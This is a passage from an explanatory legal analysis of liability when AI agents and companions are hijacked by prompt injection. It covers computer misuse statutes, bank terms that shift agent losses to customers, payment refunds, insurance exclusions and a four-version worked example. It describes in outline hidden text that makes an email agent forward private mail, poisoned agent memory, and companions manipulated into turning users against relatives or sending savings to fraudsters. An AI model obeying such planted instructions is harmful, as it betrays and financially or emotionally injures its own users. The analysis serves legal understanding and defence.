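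Fraud law doesn't help if the attacker wants only to cause distress, as with the companion that turned a user against her sister. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send a message the sender knows is false, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience. A court would have to decide whether someone who hides text for a machine to read has "sent" it to the person the machine misleads.

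The offences against computer misuse don't depend on a false statement, but they are harder to apply to hidden text:

| Law | Offence most likely to apply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2013/40 | Intentionally altering computer data without right | The harm must not be minor, and the attacker only published a page |
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 | An unauthorised act intended to impair the reliability of data | The agent's owner chose to let it read web pages |
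| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Transmitting information or a command that intentionally impairs data or a system | The agent fetched the text itself |

Stealing a password or an agent's access token and using it to enter an account is a much simpler case, because it is unauthorised access under all three. Anyone who had used the exposed tokens to post as other people's agents on Moltbook would have had a weak defence.

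### Is hidden text a form of unauthorised access?

Albert, Penney and Kumar found in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violating the CFAA?* (2024) that the law is unclear on whether prompt injection violates the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Much of the uncertainty comes from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant searched a licence plate database for money. The Supreme Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and held that the sergeant hadn't exceeded his authorised access because he was entitled to use the database, even for an improper purpose.

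A language model doesn't fit this comparison easily. Users of a public chatbot have permission to type requests, including cunning ones, and the model's usual refusal isn't obviously a closed gate. Treating every evasion of a refusal as a crime would also put researchers who look for these flaws at legal risk. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop private lawsuits.

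The case against an attacker who targets somebody else's agent is stronger. If a sender hides text in a message that makes an email agent forward private emails, the sender has used the agent to get into a mailbox that was closed to them and that the owner never gave them permission to search. It shouldn't matter much that the agent did the forwarding, just as it wouldn't matter that a burglar got in by tricking a servant into unlocking the door.

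But an attacker who only wants to change the agent's advice may obtain no information. The CFAA's damage provision is more suitable, because it covers impairment of the "integrity" of data and doesn't require the attacker to have accessed the computer. A poisoned memory fits that description fairly well, but a hidden instruction that affects a single conversation and leaves no trace is a more doubtful case.

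The English case *DPP v Lennon* (2006) suggests how a British court might handle the question of permission. A teenager sent his former employer about five million emails. He argued that a company with an email address consents to receiving emails, but the court held that this consent didn't cover messages sent to disrupt its system. By the same reasoning, someone whose agent reads web pages consents to it reading ordinary text, but not text designed to corrupt its memory.

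EU law is less helpful against an attacker when the agent has weak defences. The directive requires member states to punish illegal access only if the attacker infringed a security measure. If the vendor never tried to separate a stranger's text from the user's instructions, the attacker could argue that there was no measure to infringe. National laws can be stricter, and the directive's offence of altering data has no such condition.

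A broad reading risks covering shop owners who openly write on their pages that AI assistants should recommend their products, and people who hide jokes in their online profiles for recruiters' software to find. Requirements of intent and harm should keep most of them out of court. The companies behind the memory-planting links that Microsoft found are closer to breaking the law, because they disguised the request.

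### Why victims rarely collect from the attacker

Hidden text doesn't identify its author. The attacker can put it on a hacked website or in a review under a false name, and can do so from a country that won't help the investigation. MacCleery reports that researchers found 500 posts on Moltbook containing prompt injections, some of which planted instructions that would activate later. The delay makes it harder to trace a loss to the post, which may have disappeared by then.

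Victims may go unpaid even when the attacker is found. An American court ordered one of the creators of the Mirai botnet, then aged 22, to pay $8.6 million for separate attacks on Rutgers University. Few people could pay that much in a lifetime. A conviction can lead to compensation only if the money still exists and the authorities can reach it.

The attackers who could pay, such as the companies in Microsoft's study, will seldom have cost any one person enough to justify a lawsuit.

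### Terms that leave losses with customers

A contract can settle in advance who bears a loss. American banks began using contracts this way in late 2026, as more people gave agents access to their accounts. In October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them, as Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. Dimon also warned that responsibility for misuse could shift, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026), which relied on a social media post. Other banks issued more definite terms in November.

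Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that requests submitted through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The terms took effect on 24 November. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes stronger wording from the agreement itself, which treats an agent's transactions as authorised "without further verification". The bank doesn't review what agents do, even when an agent acts on manipulated input such as a prompt injection. A customer who withdraws an agent's access must keep evidence of the withdrawal, and remains responsible for the agent's actions until the bank has been notified.

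Other banks differ in how far they block agents and how far they hold customers responsible. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that PNC restricted unauthorised payments by agents, Citi revised its terms to treat agents' transactions as approved by the customer, and Bank of America warned people not to give agents their login details. According to Mark's *Banks warn customers* (2026), Citi may also treat a theft as authorised if the thief used login details that an agent leaked.

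The banks have a reasonable complaint, because they didn't choose the agent and can't see whether its instructions came from the customer or from a stranger's web page. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, argues that AI developers should be held responsible for the accidents. But the customer can't see the hidden text either, and she has less power than the bank to demand a safer product.

JPMorgan Chase uses that power when it is the customer. Its letter to suppliers, *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws* (2026), requires their AI systems to meet the legal requirements that the bank relies on to fulfil its own duties. A user who clicks "accept" on a companion app can't impose such requirements on the vendor.

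### How much of this the law allows

American banks can't use a contract to take away a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the federal rules under it. These laws limit a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers. The limit is $50 if she promptly reports a stolen card or code. The Wells Fargo terms apply only as far as the law permits.

The dispute is about which transactions count as unauthorised. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that a consumer who gives payment credentials to another person may be liable for transactions she never intended that person to make. The banks want to treat agents the same way. A customer could reply that software isn't a person, and that the attacker, to whom she gave no credentials, really initiated the transaction. Her argument seems stronger after a prompt injection than after an ordinary mistake by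 the agent, but no court appears to have settled the question. California is examining whether the banks' terms are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

EU payment law gives banks less freedom. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, and the consumer bears at most €50 of the loss unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank can't reduce this protection in its terms. It might still define an agent's instructions as the consumer's consent, or argue that handing over a password was grossly negligent. The directive on unfair contract terms would let her challenge a definition that made her responsible for a stranger's instructions.

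These rules cover an agent that makes a payment, but if the agent persuades its user to make the payment herself, as the teacher's companion did, she has normally authorised it. Britain gives such victims more protection. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers whom a fraudster deceives into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. They can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless she was vulnerable, and the scheme doesn't cover transfers abroad or in cryptocurrency. A British victim of a hijacked companion might therefore recover her savings from two payment firms that had no part in the hijacking.

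Vendors use protective terms as well. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* cites Nasdaq, which disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of its generative AI's output. Such a term can work between businesses, but it can't exclude a vendor's liability to an injured person under the PLD. The EU's directive on digital content also entitles consumers to software of adequate quality, including security updates, whether they pay for it or, in most cases, provide personal data instead. It provides for repair, a price reduction or an end to the contract, but leaves damages to national law, so a term that caps compensation for lost savings might be valid in some countries.

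### What insurers leave out

Insurance matters because a right to compensation is worth little against a company with no money. The PLD doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance. If a start-up goes bankrupt after an attack, its injured users may have to rely on another liable company or on a national compensation fund, if there is one.

After an agent is hijacked, a business would normally claim on two insurance policies. Cyber insurance usually pays for investigating an attack, restoring data and notifying customers, but commonly excludes bodily injury. General liability insurance traditionally covers bodily injury, but in January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for injuries and damage arising from generative AI. If a vendor's policies contain both kinds of exclusion, neither may pay when its AI companion persuades someone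 to stop seeing a doctor. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies that applies to any use of AI.

Insurers have reason to be cautious, both because the technology is new and because one hidden instruction that works against a popular model could affect thousands of companies' agents in the same week. Insurers prefer losses that happen independently, as most house fires do.

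In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering specialised policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. These policies suit a chatbot whose answers deteriorate, but they may be less useful after a hijacking, because an attack on 40 users out of 100,000 would hardly change the system's average performance.

### One hijacking in four versions

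Suppose the retired teacher's companion is hijacked in 2028. As before, she sends €20,000 to a fraudster and then needs €6,000 of treatment for depression. She lives in an EU country, the attacker cannot be found, and the companion had an avoidable weakness that let any web page change its memory. She can prove that the companion's advice led to the payment and her depression.

| Version | Who had a legal duty, besides the attacker | Who pays her | Loss that probably stays with her |
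|---|---|---|---|
| One firm sells the app and runs its own model | The vendor, for security, data protection and product safety | The vendor pays the €6,000 | The €20,000, unless data protection or national law covers it |
| The vendor uses another firm's model | The vendor, for the app and its data; the model supplier, for the model | The vendor pays the €6,000; the supplier shares liability only if its model was defective too | The same €20,000 |
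| A retailer runs the vendor's companion on its website | The retailer, for data protection and careful supervision; the vendor, for the product and for security as a processor | The vendor pays the €6,000; the retailer may also have to pay if it branded the companion or was careless | The €20,000, unless the retailer breached a duty that covers financial loss |
| She runs a volunteer's free software herself | Probably nobody, except the supplier of any rented model | Probably nobody, unless a rented model was defective | All €26,000 |

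In the second version, she could also sue the model supplier, but she can't recover the same €6,000 twice, so this matters mainly if the vendor is bankrupt. She would then have to prove that the model was defective, and the weakness in the memory, which the vendor built, wouldn't prove that.

Her best chance of recovering the €20,000 may be a claim against the retailer in the third version. If that company was a bank or pension adviser and had invited her to discuss her savings with the companion, she could argue, like the Air Canada passenger, that she had relied on the company's own advice. A bookshop that offered the companion for chatting about novels would have a much stronger defence.
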